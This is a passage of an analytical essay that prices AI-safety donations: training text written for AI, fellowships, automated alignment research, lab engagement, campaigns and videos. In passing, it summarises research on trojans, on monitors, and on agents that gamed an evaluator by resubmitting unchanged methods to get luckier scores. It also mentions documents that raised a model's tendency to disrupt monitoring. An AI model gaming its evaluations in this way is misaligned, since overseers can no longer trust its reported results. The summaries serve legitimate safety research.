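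If the text either raises the score by g points or lowers it by h points, the expected change is zero when the chance of harm is g ÷ (g + h). With a gain of 2.5 and a loss of 60, that is 4%. A highly capable model that hides its distrust would be worse than any drop in a test score could show. If a donor judges it as bad as losing 250 points, the chance of harm has to stay below 1% for the expected change to be positive.

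The documents backfire only if several things go wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a future model recognises and remembers the documents, a 20% chance that it then treats them as a deception, and a 10% chance that this leads to serious misconduct which later training fails to remove. The chance of all three is 0.6%. With a loss of 60 points, the expected harm is 0.36 points, about a seventh of the expected gain. With a loss of 250 points, it is 1.5 points, well over half of the gain. These probabilities are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. That is a good reason to label the documents, which would lower the chance that a model treats them as a deception.

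Testing helps with ordinary kinds of harm. If a trial exposed half of the harmful datasets and the company dropped them, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 2.4 points to 1.2, leaving a net gain of 1.2 points. A midtraining trial on a small model costs a few thousand dollars, which is cheap for that improvement. But a trial on a small model can't detect a problem that arises only in models with a sophisticated understanding of their own training. A donor has to rely on honest labels and on companies' trials of their most capable systems to address that risk.

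## Pricing research, lab engagement and policy work

A donor who has estimated what a dataset might achieve still needs to know what else the money could buy. A year of a safety researcher's time now costs between about $50,000 and $380,000. In late 2025, raising a sympathetic congressional candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point cost about $100,000, and a dollar spent on a good video channel bought a few hours of viewing. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to get an AI company to adopt something. Most available figures measure effort or attention, which are easier to measure than improvements in safety.

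### Research years as a unit

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built models to compare programmes that bring people into the field, including some of its own. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is roughly a year's work by an average machine-learning scientist on adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

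Three weights adjust for other kinds of work. A professor's year counts as ten scientists' years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year as a tenth of one. Ability counts in proportion, so a researcher ten times as good as average gets a weight of ten. The third weight is relevance. The Center gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and 100 to research on making models averse to power. The total for one person is:

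QARYs = role × ability × the sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in the field)

A programme's benefit is this total with the programme minus the total without it. For example, suppose a donor pays $500,000 for a talented scientist to spend a year on trojans instead of on something irrelevant to safety. An ability of 10 and a relevance of 10 give 100 QARYs, which the remaining adjustments reduce to 84, or about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

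| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a student programme | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas and 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist, mainly because it cost only about $15 per guest. Each of the roughly 350 guests adds about 0.4 QARYs. The Center assumed that guests would shift their research very slightly towards safety and that the shift would last for years. Many guests were professors, whose shifts count ten times as much. A donor couldn't spend $1 million this cost-effectively, because a conference has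 a limited number of people to invite.

The size of the shift is also the weakest input. The Center told a critic that it had based the figure on the beliefs of people who ran such programmes. The critic replied that this was fine for turning intuitions into decisions, but gave outsiders little beyond the intuitions. In the Center's defence, its assumed shifts differed between events by only a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of twenty, so the ranking depended mostly on cost. This defence holds only if the factor of two is right. If a workshop converts a hundred times as many people as a social, the ranking reverses. The Center agreed that surveying participants before and after events would be better.

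The time discount matters most for students. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay, so one research year now was worth six in eight years' time, about when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, one year now is worth only 0.23 of a year then. The estimated value of the same student's research differs by a factor of 26 between these two assumptions.

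These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They predate AI agents that can run experiments, and those agents change what a year of an engineer's or a student's work is worth. QARYs also assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so they can't help a donor choose between research and policy. The most useful lesson from these estimates is that a cheap event that reaches many people will look excellent in any model that assumes even a tiny lasting change in each person.

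### What a research year costs now

Fellowships give the clearest current prices. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, is offering fellows $6,400 a month for a 12-week programme starting in January 2027, plus up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work. That comes to about $18,000 in pay and up to $44,000 in computing, for a total of up to $62,000 per fellow. MATS also pays for housing, meals, travel and programme staff, which this total excludes.

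Anthropic offered fellows starting in mid-2026 $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, so a four-month fellowship costs about $127,000. CaML pays its staff much less, at $4,000 a month in its latest budget.

| Source of the rate | Pay for a year | Computing for a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaML | $48,000 | Little; some donated | About $50,000 |
| MATS, technical track | $77,000 | Up to $192,000 | Up to $269,000 |
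| Anthropic's fellowship | $200,000 | $180,000 | $380,000 |

The $200,000 research grant in the earlier break-even example would therefore pay for six months of work at Anthropic's rates, nine months at MATS's, or four years at CaML's. These totals exclude the time of mentors, many of whom work on safety at AI companies. If a mentor whose time costs $250 an hour spends three hours a week with an Anthropic fellow, that adds about $13,000.

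Results per dollar are harder to estimate. Anthropic reports that more than 65% of its roughly 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, which implies a cost of about $195,000 for each fellow who publishes. These publications include Li and colleagues' experiment on documents that explain a model's principles. A donor interested in writing for AI could therefore get evidence of that quality by funding one or two fellowships.

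MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. But people who apply for a safety fellowship already want such a job, and nobody has measured how many would have found one without the programme. If half of all fellows would have, the programme adds one career for every four fellows, and each added career costs $248,000. If it adds only one for every ten fellows, each costs $620,000.

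### When AI agents do the research

Those prices are for people, and agents now do some of the same work for far less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to fix ten common faults in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

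For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The rules forbade agents from using test questions as training data or copying answers from a stronger model.

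The evaluator scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

This converts into the points used for writing. Tice and colleagues measured a fall from 45% to 9%, which closed 80% of the gap to zero (36 ÷ 45).

For comparison, the team recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, gave each up to eight hours to devise a method, and paid them $150 an hour. The participants produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

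An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five of them cost $128 for the 6.4 hours they took to pass the best human idea. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Running the five agents for the full 48 hours costs $960. A search of about 150 methods also uses around 75 chip-hours for training, which cost $200 to $265 at October 2026 prices for H100s (the team used the newer H200, which usually costs a little more). A complete search therefore costs about as much as one researcher's working day.

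In two runs on sycophancy with the whole system, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. For a model that gave in to users 40% of the time, that would be a fall of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. At $1,200 a search, each point would cost $100 to $130. Like the cost of the cheap text in earlier experiments, this figure is for a small test model rather than one that people use.

The contest was also unfair to the people. They had one attempt each and saw no results, while the agents kept the best of about 150 methods, a procedure that favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the same gap that makes S so uncertain for donated text. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged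 method to try for a luckier score.

In another experiment directly relevant to writing for AI, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly stronger model to train, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

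A company with such an agent can write and test its own dataset in under three days. This pushes U even closer to zero for a donated dataset that targets a fault the company already measures, and for a grant to a human researcher to find a better training method for a known fault.

Automation has done less to reduce the cost of deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues accepted each test only after extensive checks, and methods that the agents tuned on a single test didn't generalise. The agents couldn't work on faults that had no test. A donor paying for human time should therefore prefer people who find new faults and build reliable tests for them, because agents can then reuse each test cheaply. The same applies to groups promoting unusual values. CaML, for example, might achieve more with a good test of how models treat animals than with another million stories.

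### Getting a company to adopt something

Lab engagement succeeds when a company adopts a test, a dataset or a training method. In one case, a fellow in Anthropic's own fellowship devised a way to block whole classes of jailbreak using only a handful of examples, and the method became a key component of the company's safeguards for its more dangerous models. A fellowship costs $127,000 at 2026 rates, which is a lower bound on the cost of such a success because most fellows don't have one. If this were the only method the company had adopted from 200 fellows, the cost would be about $25 million. The true figure lies between the two, and it applies to people whom Anthropic chose and whose mentors worked there.

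Outsiders have a harder time getting a company to train on their documents. CaML has talked to several people at leading AI companies, who thought its research was promising and knew of nobody else doing it. Some have endorsed the project anonymously. This is encouraging, but it doesn't commit any company to training on CaML's documents, and CaML lists a lack of interest inside the companies as one way the project could fail.

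The most specific public encouragement on CaML's funding page came from Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that he was excited about CompassionBench and similar measures of how models treat animals. He did not mention the training documents. One comment is weak evidence of a preference for tests, but such a preference makes sense for busy staff, who can run a test without changing the model, whereas a dataset needs weeks of checking and a trial. CaML has put one of its tests on Inspect, a widely used tool for evaluating models, and publicises the scores of leading models in the hope that companies will compete.

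Nobody has published an estimate of how much an hour of meetings or a well-packaged test changes the chance of adoption, but the formula can be used to value a given change. Suppose a dataset has a 10% chance of use, would lower a model's misalignment rate by 2.5 points after later training if used, and has a U of 0.5. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 points. If 200 hours of engagement at $50 an hour raise the chance of use to 20%, the expected gain doubles, and the extra 0.125 points cost $10,000. Spending the same $10,000 on another billion tokens would probably add much less, since the experiments suggest that a few hundred million are enough for a late training stage.

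In this example, the writing reaches its audience through lab engagement. A donor who funds the text without the engagement pays most of the cost but gets little of the benefit. An openly published dataset needs less engagement, but a company that trials one, as OpenAI has, is still some way from using it in a product.

Writing also competes with other lab engagement for the limited attention of a company's safety staff. They can't spend the eight engineer-weeks that a donated dataset might take to check on an outside group's monitoring method or a new test for deception. A donor who cares about alignment in general should count that time even though the company pays for it. The loss is greatest at companies with small safety teams, which are also the least likely to have written such text themselves.

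### What a donation to policy buys

The most careful published cost estimate for policy work covers one congressional campaign. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2025 he announced his campaign for the US House of Representatives. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated that each $85,000 given on the first day would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point.

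Neyman started from a guess that the campaign could gain one vote for every $300 it spent, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. There was about a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes. Dividing $300,000 by 1.6 gives about $190,000 per percentage point added to his chance of winning. Early money also attracts endorsements, which made it 2.5 times as valuable on launch day and twice as valuable for the rest of 2025. Neyman then reduced the value of the money by a tenth because a well-funded Bores would provoke opponents to spend more, which brought the cost to $85,000 per point on launch day and $105,000 later in the year.

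Neyman guessed that a victory would reduce existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, by about 1 in 5,000. Bores might steer a billion dollars of the federal budget towards AI safety, improve other people's AI bills, sponsor a major law when the politics allowed, or rise to a more powerful office. A hundred points at $85,000 each come to $8.5 million, so reducing existential risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) would cost $4.25 million. One commenter compared this with a threshold they had seen for a good bet, $100 million per basis point.

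The first half of the estimate deserves more trust than the second, because past elections give some guidance on it. In a replication that replaced Neyman's single numbers with ranges, the middle half of the estimates fell between $36,000 and $380,000 per point. That range is wide mostly because the cost of a vote is so uncertain. No data supports the second half, the 1 in 5,000, and changing it by a factor of ten changes the final price by the same factor.

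Six months later the price per point had risen about fourfold. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman estimated that $3,500 would gain about five votes and a little over 0.01 points, or nearly $350,000 per point. Other groups were spending heavily on the race, so each extra dollar achieved less, and the last deadline for donations to signal strength had passed. Volunteers could gain a vote with five to ten hours of phone calls or canvassing, or with about an hour of talking to people they already knew in the district.

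Bores lost in June 2026 by 39% to 35%, with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Super PACs, which can spend without limit but can't coordinate with a candidate, had spent more than $19 million supporting him on AI safety grounds. Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI investors, had spent more than $8 million against him.

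Bores's loss is consistent with the estimate, since Neyman never put his chance of winning above 30%. But the race shows how badly a marginal price predicts the effect of a large sum. At $350,000 per point, $19 million should have raised Bores's chances by 54 points. His odds on a prediction market rose only from 10% in November to 31% on the eve of the vote. Even if the money caused that whole rise, each point cost about $900,000, and publicity probably caused some of the rise. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an opponent of Leading the Future who credits the backlash against its attacks with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat.

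A large funder couldn't have gotten Neyman's price anyway, because US law limited each person to $3,500 for the primary and allowed only citizens and permanent residents to give. Donations are also public, which may hurt a donor's chances of getting a federal government job.

The published figures for policy work outside elections are much rougher. Neyman's "admittedly wild guess" is that an extra career in AI governance costs $500,000 to $1 million. This assumes that a low two-digit percentage of a training fellowship's fellows would not have had such a career without it. ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, titled its funding case *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A reader objected that the number rested on a footnote describing the probabilities as mostly gut feeling.

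The two guesses can still be compared. At Neyman's launch-day price, $50 million would reduce existential risk by about 12 basis points. A 10% chance of a ban would match that if one year of funding were enough and the ban reduced the risk by 1.2 percentage points. If the campaign took five years, the ban would have to reduce it by 6 points. Many people who worry about superintelligence would accept either figure, so ControlAI looks like the better buy on these numbers, though that conclusion depends on the guessed 10%.

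Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost per AI law passed, or of what a typical policy group achieves per dollar. Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations in a report for the research group Rethink Priorities and concluded that policy advocacy and communication are neglected compared with research. That is a reason to expect an extra dollar to achieve more in advocacy and communication than in research.

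### Minutes of attention per dollar

Public communication is the closest relative of writing for AI that anyone has measured. Both spread a message widely and hope that it changes later behaviour. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, who has funded CaML and sat on its board, and Austin Chen compared YouTube and TikTok channels about AI safety by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

(minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

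The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI risk. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Good channels scored about 150 to 300. A Super Bowl advertisement would score about 24, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

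Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips show how much the weights matter. By his count, people watched them for 4.15 million minutes over 13 weeks. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, which gives 160 minutes per dollar. The original ranking's quality weight of about 0.1 would reduce that to a score of 16. Trazzi argued for weights of 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1 and leave the score at roughly 160. The tenfold difference comes entirely from judgement. Errors in the data were as large. The first version of the ranking counted only about a tenth of the minutes people spent on Trazzi's clips. Miles calculated that it also understated his own cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 12, because it overstated his funding and left out his videos on another channel. Part of that gap comes from a dispute over whether to count years of unpaid work as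 a cost.

Trazzi (2025) also argued, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, that viewing time is the wrong measure if donors want people to act. A video by the small channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A more polished video by Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, drew about 18 times as many views but, as far as he could tell, led to many fewer emails. Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the number of successful actions per view.

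He had a stake in the matter because his own channels had ranked low, but the example is a good one. Abramovitch replied that minutes are a fair proxy for engagement and that people seldom act on a one-minute clip. Counting emails also has limits, since it misses viewers who change careers years later, and nobody knows how much 2,000 emails affect a law.

An essay written for AI can also earn a score in this unit through its human readers. If 1,000 people each spend 12 minutes on a 3,000-word essay that cost $500 to write, it gets 24 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. It would need 6,250 readers to reach 150 minutes per dollar. The benefit from human readers doesn't depend on any company's training decisions, and for most essays it will be much easier to observe than an effect on a model.

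### Which prices share a unit

The unit for measuring the benefit of writing is percentage points off the misalignment rate of a model that people use. Automated research and lab engagement fit this unit best. Automated research closes a measurable share of the gap to good behaviour, and lab engagement raises P for work whose effect can be measured. Even for these two, the points come from different tests, so a one-point drop in sycophancy may be worth more or less than a one-point drop in blackmail.

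Converting a human research year into points also requires guessing the chance that it produces a method a company adopts and how many points that method is worth. Converting the policy figures requires expressing V, the value of a point, as a reduction in existential risk. At Neyman's launch-day price, $10,000 buys a reduction of about 1 in 4 million, so a $10,000 dataset with an expected gain of 0.1 points is equally cost-effective if a full point reduces existential risk by about 1 in 400,000. QARYs and viewer-minutes take two steps to convert, because someone would first have to estimate what a research year or an hour of viewing achieves.

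| Option | Price | Same unit as writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research on a known fault | About $1,200 a search, or $100 to $130 a point in a small model | Yes, once a company adopts the method |
| Lab engagement | No published price | Yes, through P |
| Human research | $50,000 to $380,000 a year | With a guess at points per year |
| Programmes to attract researchers | 4.7 to 29,000 QARYs per $1 million | No |
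| Bores's campaign | $85,000 to $350,000 per point of winning chance | Only through V |
| ControlAI's campaign | $50 million a year for a 10% chance of a ban | Only through V |
| Videos about AI safety | 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar for good channels | No, though an essay's human readers can be counted the same way |

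## Combining the numbers into one comparison

To compare a year of research with an essay, a donor has to guess what the research will achieve. The guess matters less if the same option would be more cost-effective with a figure ten times higher or lower, so the donor should change each input in turn to see whether the result holds.

### A worked example

A convenient unit is one full dose, the benefit of making good text 1% of a company's corpus. Tice and colleagues used that share in their main experiment. Every input in the table is illustrative.

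| Input | Illustrative value | Earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | $1,000 for 4,000 tokens | Working out what the text costs |
| Generated corpus | $10,000 for 2 billion tokens | Working out what the text costs |
| Company's whole corpus | 15 trillion tokens, so 1% is 150 billion | Estimating how much one writer's text weighs in a corpus |
| Share of the effect that survives later training | 0.1 | Estimating what the text does to a model |
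| Chance of inclusion | 0.1 | Estimating how much one writer's text weighs in a corpus |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.1 | Discounting for what would happen anyway and for harm |
| Research year | $150,000, with a 1% chance of an adopted method worth one full dose | Pricing research, lab engagement and policy work |

The research year is worth 1% of a dose on average, so buying a whole dose through research costs $15 million. The 1% already accounts for the chances that the method fails, that no company adopts it, that later training undoes it, and that a company would have found it anyway. To match research per dollar, the $1,000 essay must be worth 1/15,000 of a dose and the $10,000 corpus must be worth 1/1,500.

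If the effect is proportional to the number of tokens, the essay delivers about 3 hundred-millionths of a dose, which is 2,500 times too little before any discounts. Even if a fast writer produced the essay for $50, it would still fall short by a factor of 125.

The generated corpus does much better. Its two billion tokens are 1.3% of a dose, twenty times what it needs. But if the text has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the company's filters, a tenth of its effect survives later training, and the company's own text would have achieved nine tenths of what remains, the corpus delivers an expected 1/75,000 of a dose, a fiftieth of what it needs. With the same discounts, the essay falls short by a factor of 2.5 million.

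Buying more text doesn't help, because the cost rises as fast as the effect. A larger company corpus widens the shortfall. With DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the generated corpus would fall short by a factor of 110. Silverbook's billion tokens would have cost $17,500 at his proposal's rate, and they fall short by a factor of 175 even with the smaller 15-trillion-token corpus.

### When a company uses the dataset

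A company that accepts a donated dataset sets the dose itself, so the dataset's share of the whole corpus no longer matters. Suppose the company would give its model a full dose. If the discounts for survival and replacement each still reduce the value tenfold, the adopted dataset is worth a hundredth of a dose, the same as the research year. The break-even chance of adoption is therefore the project's cost divided by the research year's cost of $150,000.

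| Supplied dataset | Cost | Break-even chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | $10,000 | 7% |
| Text and 200 hours of engagement with the company | $20,000 | 13% |
| Stories like those of Tice and colleagues, with one full test | $63,000 to $79,000 | 42% to 53% |
| CaML's whole first budget | $159,000 | Over 100% |

On these numbers a dataset that cost as much as CaML's first budget couldn't match research through one company, even if that company were certain to use it. It would need a second company, or better odds that the effect lasts and is not a duplicate. (The budget also paid for CaML's tests, which have a value of their own.)

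Another sign of interest from companies, besides OpenAI's trial, is Aaron Silverbook's report that some people at AI labs were already experimenting with his 5,000 novels.

Companies also have a reason not to adopt the dataset. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower, on average, across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. Some of that drop could be chance, since they trained each version only once, but a company that competes on such tests will want to know how much of it is real. The research year is a better choice than the $20,000 dataset for a donor who puts the chance of adoption at 5%, but the dataset is better for one who puts it at 20%.

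### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The last column gives the chance of adoption that the $20,000 dataset needs.

| Change | Essay | Generated corpus on the open web | Supplied dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million times short | 50 times short | 13% |
| Research succeeds 0.1% of the time, not 1% | 250,000 times short | 5 times short | 1.3% |
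| 0.9 of the effect would not have happened anyway | 280,000 times short | 6 times short | 1.5% |
| 0.7 of the effect survives later training | 360,000 times short | 7 times short | 1.9% |
| Effect grows with the square root of the dose | 410 times short | 6 times short | 13% |
| 500 million tokens are a full dose in any corpus | 8,300 times short | 1.5 times ahead | 13% |

The essay is less cost-effective than the other alignment work in every row. The generated corpus is more cost-effective in only one row, where a fixed number of tokens is enough however large the company's corpus is. For the supplied dataset, three of the changes reduce the required chance of adoption to 2% or less, a chance many donors would accept.

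The 1% success rate for research is a guess and may be too high. One known adoption among Anthropic's roughly 200 fellows would be a rate of 0.5%, and those fellows had mentors inside the company. But the open-web corpus breaks even only if research succeeds as rarely as once in 5,000 years of work. At $150,000 a year, that is $750 million per adopted method, which is hard to believe when automated agents can already find methods for known faults in days.

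**Survival** depends more on what the company does later than on how much text it accepts. Baines and colleagues varied the dose from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that changing the later examples affected their models' choices more than changing the dose did. To test what happens when later training leaves something out, they demonstrated only five of their fictional charter's seven rules in the later examples. Their largest model followed the two missing rules 19% of the time without documents about the charter and 53% of the time with them. In a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The documents closed 42% of the gap to perfect conduct in the largest model and 15% in the smaller one. They helped less when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, so a group supplying a dataset should include worked examples.

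**Proportionality.** The best new evidence for a fixed number of tokens comes from O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without picking up its bad behaviour. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special "quarantine" mode. They then trained it to give risky advice in that mode and measured how often it gave such advice outside it.

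A model that had seen none of the documents gave risky advice 49% of the time. Training on ten million tokens of them had little effect. The rate was 26% with 300 million tokens and 38% with 1.8 billion.

A few hundred million tokens therefore had a large effect on a model 17 times the size of the one Tice and colleagues used. But O'Brien and colleagues added the documents late in training, and in their main runs the documents made up half of the text at that stage. Their result supports a fixed number for a dataset that a company agrees to use. It provides little evidence about stories scattered through 15 trillion tokens of web pages, the case where a fixed number would reverse the ranking.

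The rise at 1.8 billion tokens is a reason not to send a company as much text as possible. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that, in large quantities, the descriptions of misbehaviour influenced the model more than the statement that it belonged in quarantine. Plain stories about good AIs don't have that problem, though they may have others. The same settings also didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion, so a donor can't assume that the best amount of text for one model will suit another.

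The weak result at 10 million tokens doesn't prove that small doses do nothing. If the effect were proportional to the number of tokens, the result at 300 million would imply a fall of less than one point at 10 million, which is easy to miss.

A smaller dose may not mean a smaller effect. *Shallow Beliefs* tested its documents at three dilutions, with roughly 56,000, 11,000 and 1,500 mixed into ordinary text. Misalignment was above the baseline at all three doses, and slightly higher at the two smaller ones than at the largest. A single test, about disrupting monitoring, drove the increase. If other text intended to help also increases misalignment, the project has negative value and can't break even, however little it costs.

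If a question is thinly covered, with only 200 documents in the corpus, one essay adds half a percent to that coverage, provided the model treats the question as separate from related ones. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a full dose was about 11% of the AI-related text, so by this measure the essay delivers about 1/22 of a dose on its question. If 90% of the effect would not have happened anyway, and the other two discounts stay at a tenth, the essay delivers six times the required amount.

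But this dose covers only one question, while the research method improves conduct in general. The essay breaks even only if getting its question right is worth at least a sixth as much as good conduct in general. Few questions that important have only 200 documents about them.

The same trade-off applies to a dataset about animals. Because companies are less likely to write such text themselves, the required chance of adoption falls from 13% to 1.5%. If the donor thinks AIs' treatment of animals matters a tenth as much as their conduct in general, the required chance rises back to 15%. So the choice depends on a moral judgement that experiments can't settle, and the size of the effect is also uncertain. Brazilek and Tidmarsh expect text like theirs to have a substantially larger effect on leading models than on the small open model they used, but they note that adding the text last may have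 amplified the effect they measured.

### Why the average differs from the middle guess

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because several inputs can be wrong at the same time. Suppose the three discounts on the open-web corpus are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1. That gives 27 equally likely combinations.

| Combined discount | Combinations out of 27 | Corpus compared with research |
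|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 times better |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 times better |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5 times worse |
| 0.001 | 7 | 50 times worse |
| 0.0001 or less | 10 | At least 500 times worse |

The median of the 27 combinations is 0.001, which is also the product of the three middle guesses. The mean is about 0.051, roughly fifty times higher. The corpus breaks even with research at 0.05, so it is very slightly better on average, although it is worse in 23 of the 27 combinations.

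The mean is so much higher because a tenfold error upwards adds far more than a tenfold error downwards subtracts. Moving one discount from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.9, while moving it to 0.01 subtracts only 0.09. A donor who wants the largest expected benefit should use the mean. Multiplying best guesses will make a long-shot project look worse than it is.

However, almost three quarters of this mean comes from the one combination in which every discount is 1. In that case the company collects all the text, its later training leaves the effect intact, and it would never have written anything similar. These are unlikely to all be true, since a company that takes such care to preserve the effect of good text will probably write its own. Without that combination, the corpus falls short by a factor of 3.5 on average. The donor also has to average over research's possible chances of success. If these are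 0.1%, 1% and 10%, all equally likely, the average is 3.7%, and research is again more than three times better.

Multiplying best guesses can also make an estimate too high. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models how much of its GDP the United States should spend on preventing a catastrophe from AI. Jones's best guesses include a 1% risk of extinction that spending could halve, and a value of $10 million per life. With these guesses, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. When he instead drew the uncertain inputs at random from ranges around his guesses, 10 million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of the draws.

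The average fell because Jones's model has diminishing returns. Doubling the risk raises optimal spending by about 7 points, to 23.2% of GDP, whereas removing the risk lowers it by 15.8 points, to zero. The direction of the error therefore depends on the formula, and the safe method is to calculate the result across the whole range of inputs and then average the results.

### Why the option with the least evidence tends to look best

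A donor who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, but each estimate contains a random error. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations of that error above zero. With thirty options, it is about 2 standard deviations above, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

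If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the right one to pick, even if that estimate is too optimistic. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, makes this point. Picking the top option becomes less reliable when some options have much better evidence than others.

The blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The programmes' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 lives for the other, more speculative half. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but a speculative programme ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved almost twice as many lives as trusting the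 ranking.

Estimates in AI safety can have the same problem. ControlAI's campaign looked more cost-effective than Alex Bores's because of an estimated 10% chance of success that was based mostly on gut feeling. A supplied dataset can also look excellent because of a hopeful guess, since nobody has a record of past adoptions to check the guess against.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the donor would have expected beforehand. The weight on the new estimate is:

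weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In the simulation, this gives a weight of 0.8 for the well-evidenced programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With these weights, the evaluator chose correctly 75% of the time.

For writing, it makes sense to apply the weight to factors of ten. Suppose a donor initially expects a dataset and a research year to be equally good per dollar. True differences between such options are typically a factor of ten, and the donor's estimates are typically off by a factor of a hundred, so the weight is again 0.2. An estimate that the dataset is 100 times better then shrinks to 2.5 times better.

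The correction also shrinks unfavourable estimates. The open-web corpus goes from 50 times worse than research to about twice as bad, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about its three discounts. The essay goes from 2.5 million times worse than research to 19 times worse.

These weights are guesses, because nobody can observe the true spread of effects or of errors. A donor also has to avoid correcting twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment, and titotal thinks a further correction would be a mistake. A donor who has cut the effect of good text to a tenth because the experiments conflict has likewise already made part of this correction.

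### Jones's estimate and the value at stake

Some people argue that so much depends on AI going well that even a tiny chance of improving the outcome is worth paying for. The claim that so much is at stake has good support. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. Jones reaches such figures without counting future generations.

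In his model, the share of income to spend, s, follows from three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones offers 0.01 as a plausible minimum for effectiveness, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of an average person's consumption. Their product is 1.8%. Only the risk and the value of a life measure what is at stake. Effectiveness describes all safety spending together, and Jones assumes its value rather than measuring it. If spending were one-fifth as effective as in his main case, the right amount to spend would be zero, even with each life valued at $10 million.

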